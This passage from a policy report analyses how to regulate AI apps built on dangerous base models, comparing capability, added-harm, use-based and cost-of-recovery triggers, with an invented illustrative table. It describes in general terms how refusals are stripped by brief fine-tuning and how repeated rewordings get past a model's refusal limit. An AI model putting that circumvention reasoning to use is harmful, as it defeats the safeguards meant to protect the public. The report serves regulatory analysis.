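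Technical rules also encourage companies to design around them. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique for altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random genetic changes, which may be at least as risky.

A use-based rule regulates an AI product according to what people use it for, so it treats a cooking app like any other cooking app. The EU's rules on AI systems already work roughly this way, as do catch-all export controls. The company that makes the app has almost nothing extra to do, and officials can act against anyone who uses the app to plan an attack, whatever model it contains.

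A dangerous use may become visible only when the attack happens, and punishing the attacker afterwards cannot undo an epidemic. Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers as a last resort for such cases, under three conditions: rules based on use are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. They suggest that biological weapons might be such a case.

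They also want regulators to look at every step an attacker has to complete. Someone making a biological weapon needs materials and a laboratory, so governments can screen orders for biological materials and license work with dangerous agents. Where those barriers are strong, apps need less regulation. Hacking has fewer such barriers, so a purely use-based rule is weakest against hacking, which is also the danger best demonstrated in current open-weight models.

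### Cost of recovery

A cost-of-recovery test measures how much money, skill and data someone would need to restore an ability that a developer has hidden, blocked or kept out. Parts of this idea are already in use. US export rules for switched-off encryption depend on how the manufacturer locks the function, and FAR.AI has estimated the price of jailbreaking leading models. Two of the axes on Anthropic's scale, ease of weaponization and discoverability, measure something similar.

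The advantage of this approach is that developers get credit for safeguards in proportion to how well they work. Trained refusals in an open-weight model would get almost no credit, because a short training run removes them. Filtering the training data would get more, because filtered models have withstood much more retraining than models with other protections. A filtered model technically lacks the dangerous capability, so the capability isn't latent, but a regulator can still ask what it would take to add it.

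Testers would have to measure how much effort it takes to get a restricted answer, as well as how often a model refuses. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets a limit of fewer than 1 answer to every 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one answer in 14 attempts. An attacker might therefore need only a few minutes to get an answer from a model that meets the limit.

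The cost of recovery is more informative alongside the cost of the alternatives. Let R be the cost of recovering an ability from a product, and A the cost of getting the same ability from the cheapest other source. The product then saves an attacker:

$$S = \max(0,\; A - R)$$

The table applies this to help with biology from a cooking app that stores its model on the device. All the figures are invented.

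| Model inside the app | R | A | Saving to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model anyone can download | $500 | $500 | None |
| A filtered model, when an equally capable unfiltered one is public | $300,000 | $500 | None |
| A private, unfiltered model, better than any public one | $500 | $5 million | About $5 million |
| The same private model, trained on filtered data | $300,000 | $5 million | $4.7 million |

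Filtering does little in any of these cases. It makes no difference when an attacker can download an unfiltered model instead. In the last row, it makes recovery 600 times as expensive, but the app is still by far the cheapest route. Filtering would protect people best if the developers of all the strongest models used it and if it made recovery about as expensive as the alternatives.

The real cost of recovering an ability is hard to measure. The amount testers spend to recover it is only an upper limit, because an attacker may find a cheaper way. Like other findings about a model, an estimate of R would need an expiry date, and officials would have to check regularly whether anyone had posted a restored copy online.

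### Base developers, modifiers, hosts and sellers

Regulators also have to decide who must act when a trigger is met. Duties on downstream developers could affect many people and companies. When Williams, Schuett and Anderljung were writing, Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. During 2023, the number of organisations using a Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models rose from over 1,000 to over 18,000.

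Governments could place duties directly on those who modify a model, such as testing the modified version for new dangers or avoiding training data about weapons. A regulator could then stop a dangerous modification without waiting for the base developer to act. The cost would fall hardest on small firms, though, and many of them wouldn't have the access or expertise to notice that they had weakened a safeguard. The regulator would also have to supervise thousands of these firms.

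A government could instead require base developers to limit harmful modification, for example by screening customers, restricting fine-tuning, monitoring modified models and warning customers which changes are risky. Far fewer companies would have to comply, and several already do some of this. But base developers might respond by banning useful modifications or watching their customers too closely. If the law covered only base developers, a developer could also set up a subsidiary to do training it was not allowed to do itself. Most of these measures would be impractical for open-weight models.

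Williams, Schuett and Anderljung also consider leaving the matter to voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness. Tort law doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong. But an injured person may struggle to prove what a developer did, and courts develop new rules slowly. A contract could also shift the cost of a claim between the base developer and the recipe company. Compensation from a small recipe company would cover little of the harm from a catastrophe.

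Their recommendation is to issue guidance for everyone, regulate base developers, and monitor modifiers to see whether they need duties as well. For the last step they sketch three questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
2. Has the modifier intentionally or knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way?
3. Does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk?

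Modifiers would have duties if the answer is yes to the first question and to at least one of the other two. A warning from the base developer, or a large gain in skill at high-risk tasks, could count as a reason under the third question. Modifiers who meet this test would have to register, then show either that they had not made the risk unacceptable or that they had put effective safeguards in place.

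This approach fits the evidence on fine-tuning better than a compute threshold alone. However, it misses companies that weaken a safeguard by accident, because they do not know they have done so. Base developers could narrow this gap by supplying a short refusal test for customers to run after fine-tuning. A company that saw a bad result would then fall within the second or third question. The test would have to be compulsory, because some companies would otherwise skip it to avoid learning of a problem.

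Hosts and sellers are a separate problem, and Williams, Schuett and Anderljung leave model hubs and hosting providers for further research. Each company's options depend on what it controls. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for customers can put classifiers around it, even if it had no part in training it. A hub that offers downloads can remove a model but can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. An app store can do still less, but it could ask makers to declare which base model an app contains. Officials could then find the affected apps when testers discover a problem.

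Existing liability law doesn't settle how to divide the blame. Wang and colleagues explain that the supplier of a part is generally liable only if the part was defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in that work. This rule assumes a court can still tell the part from the product. Fine-tuning changes the part itself, so a court would have to reconstruct who changed what and how each change led to the harm.

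### Access for verified users

Some of the conflict comes from applying one rule to every user. A provider can give the public a restricted product and let verified professionals use more of the model. Anthropic expects to block high-risk security work in Fable 5 until it can better limit access to "known good actors". Identity checks and signed contracts can help establish who is asking and whether they have permission, which a classifier can't determine from the request alone.

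Verified access would have helped the staff at Hugging Face who couldn't get American models to analyse malicious code. It could also simplify the rules for narrow apps. A cooking app doesn't need advanced hacking or virology capabilities, so its maker could rent the restricted version by default. Only companies that wanted those capabilities would have to go through checks.

The checks would favour users who are easy to verify. A large bank would probably qualify, while an independent researcher or a student in a poorer country might not. Criminals would have a reason to steal verified accounts, and a vetted employee can still misuse one. Providers would therefore need to keep monitoring verified users, as OpenAI does in its trusted-access programmes.

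Restricting access to a model also achieves less if outsiders can rebuild it. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether coding agents can recreate specialised biology models from limited public information. If agents become good at this, publishing a paper about a model may undo much of the protection a developer hoped to gain by withholding it.

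### Monitoring open weights

Nobody can verify users once a model's weights are public, so a government has to decide whether to restrict publication, monitor the results or encourage openness. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of the agency's 2024 report, sets out the arguments for each. Restrictions could make models trained on biological data harder to obtain. But they could also slow safety research and push developers abroad, and the risk would remain if other countries kept publishing.

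The report favoured monitoring. The government would continually evaluate open and closed models, gather evidence from developers and outside testers, and build the capacity to respond if a risk became unacceptable. This would give officials time to hire experts and let them target later rules more narrowly. It would also cost public money, require companies to disclose sensitive information, and leave dangerous models available during the monitoring.

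Since 2024, US officials have done more to monitor dangerous capabilities than to respond to them. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 gave defenders useful warning of what open-weight models could do. But the US control on model weights exempted open-weight models, and officials never enforced it. The bills that would let the government block a dangerous release are still before Congress, and an American law would be hard to enforce against a Chinese company that publishes its weights at home.

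NTIA's concern about other countries has also become more pressing as Chinese open-weight models have spread. Monitoring still helps defenders decide what to repair first. But if officials use it to decide when to restrict a model, they need to state what result would lead them to act. Otherwise, they can keep monitoring while the risk rises.

### The triggers applied to three products

The table below is analysis and does not state current law. In it, products A and B run on the same hosted model, which is better at hacking than any public model. Product C contains an open-weight model that anyone can download and that can also help with attacks. Small companies make B and C, and neither has taught its model any new dangerous skill.

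| Trigger | A: hosted general assistant | B: cooking or tutoring app on a rented hosted model | C: the same app with open weights on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case capability | Regulate | Regulate, because the base model is dangerous | Regulate, for the same reason |
| Added harm | Regulate, because attackers can't get the full ability elsewhere | Regulate only if the app is easier to misuse than A | Leave alone, because the same model is free to download |
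| Actual use | Act against harmful uses, which the provider may detect | Treat as a cooking or tutoring app; the provider may detect misuse but not who is responsible | Treat as a cooking or tutoring app, although nobody may see misuse |
| Cost of recovery | Regulate if jailbreaks are cheap | Regulate if jailbreaks are cheap or the provider's classifiers don't cover the app | Regulate, because removing refusals is cheap |

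The triggers conflict most over product C, whose model has a dangerous ability that is easy to unlock but whose app gives an attacker nothing new. Much of the conflict disappears if a regulator assesses the release of the base model separately from the sale of the app. When a developer first publishes weights that are more dangerous than anything public, the added harm may be large and the dangerous ability easy to unlock. By the time a recipe company copies those weights into an app, attackers already have them, and a duty on the company can't remove that access.

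For product B, the answer depends on how dangerous the base model is, how hard a jailbreak is, and whether the provider's classifiers check the app's traffic. The provider can find out all of these, but the app's maker usually can't do so alone. The maker knows what the app is for and who its customers are, which matters more for protecting a child from unsuitable advice than for stopping a cyberattack.
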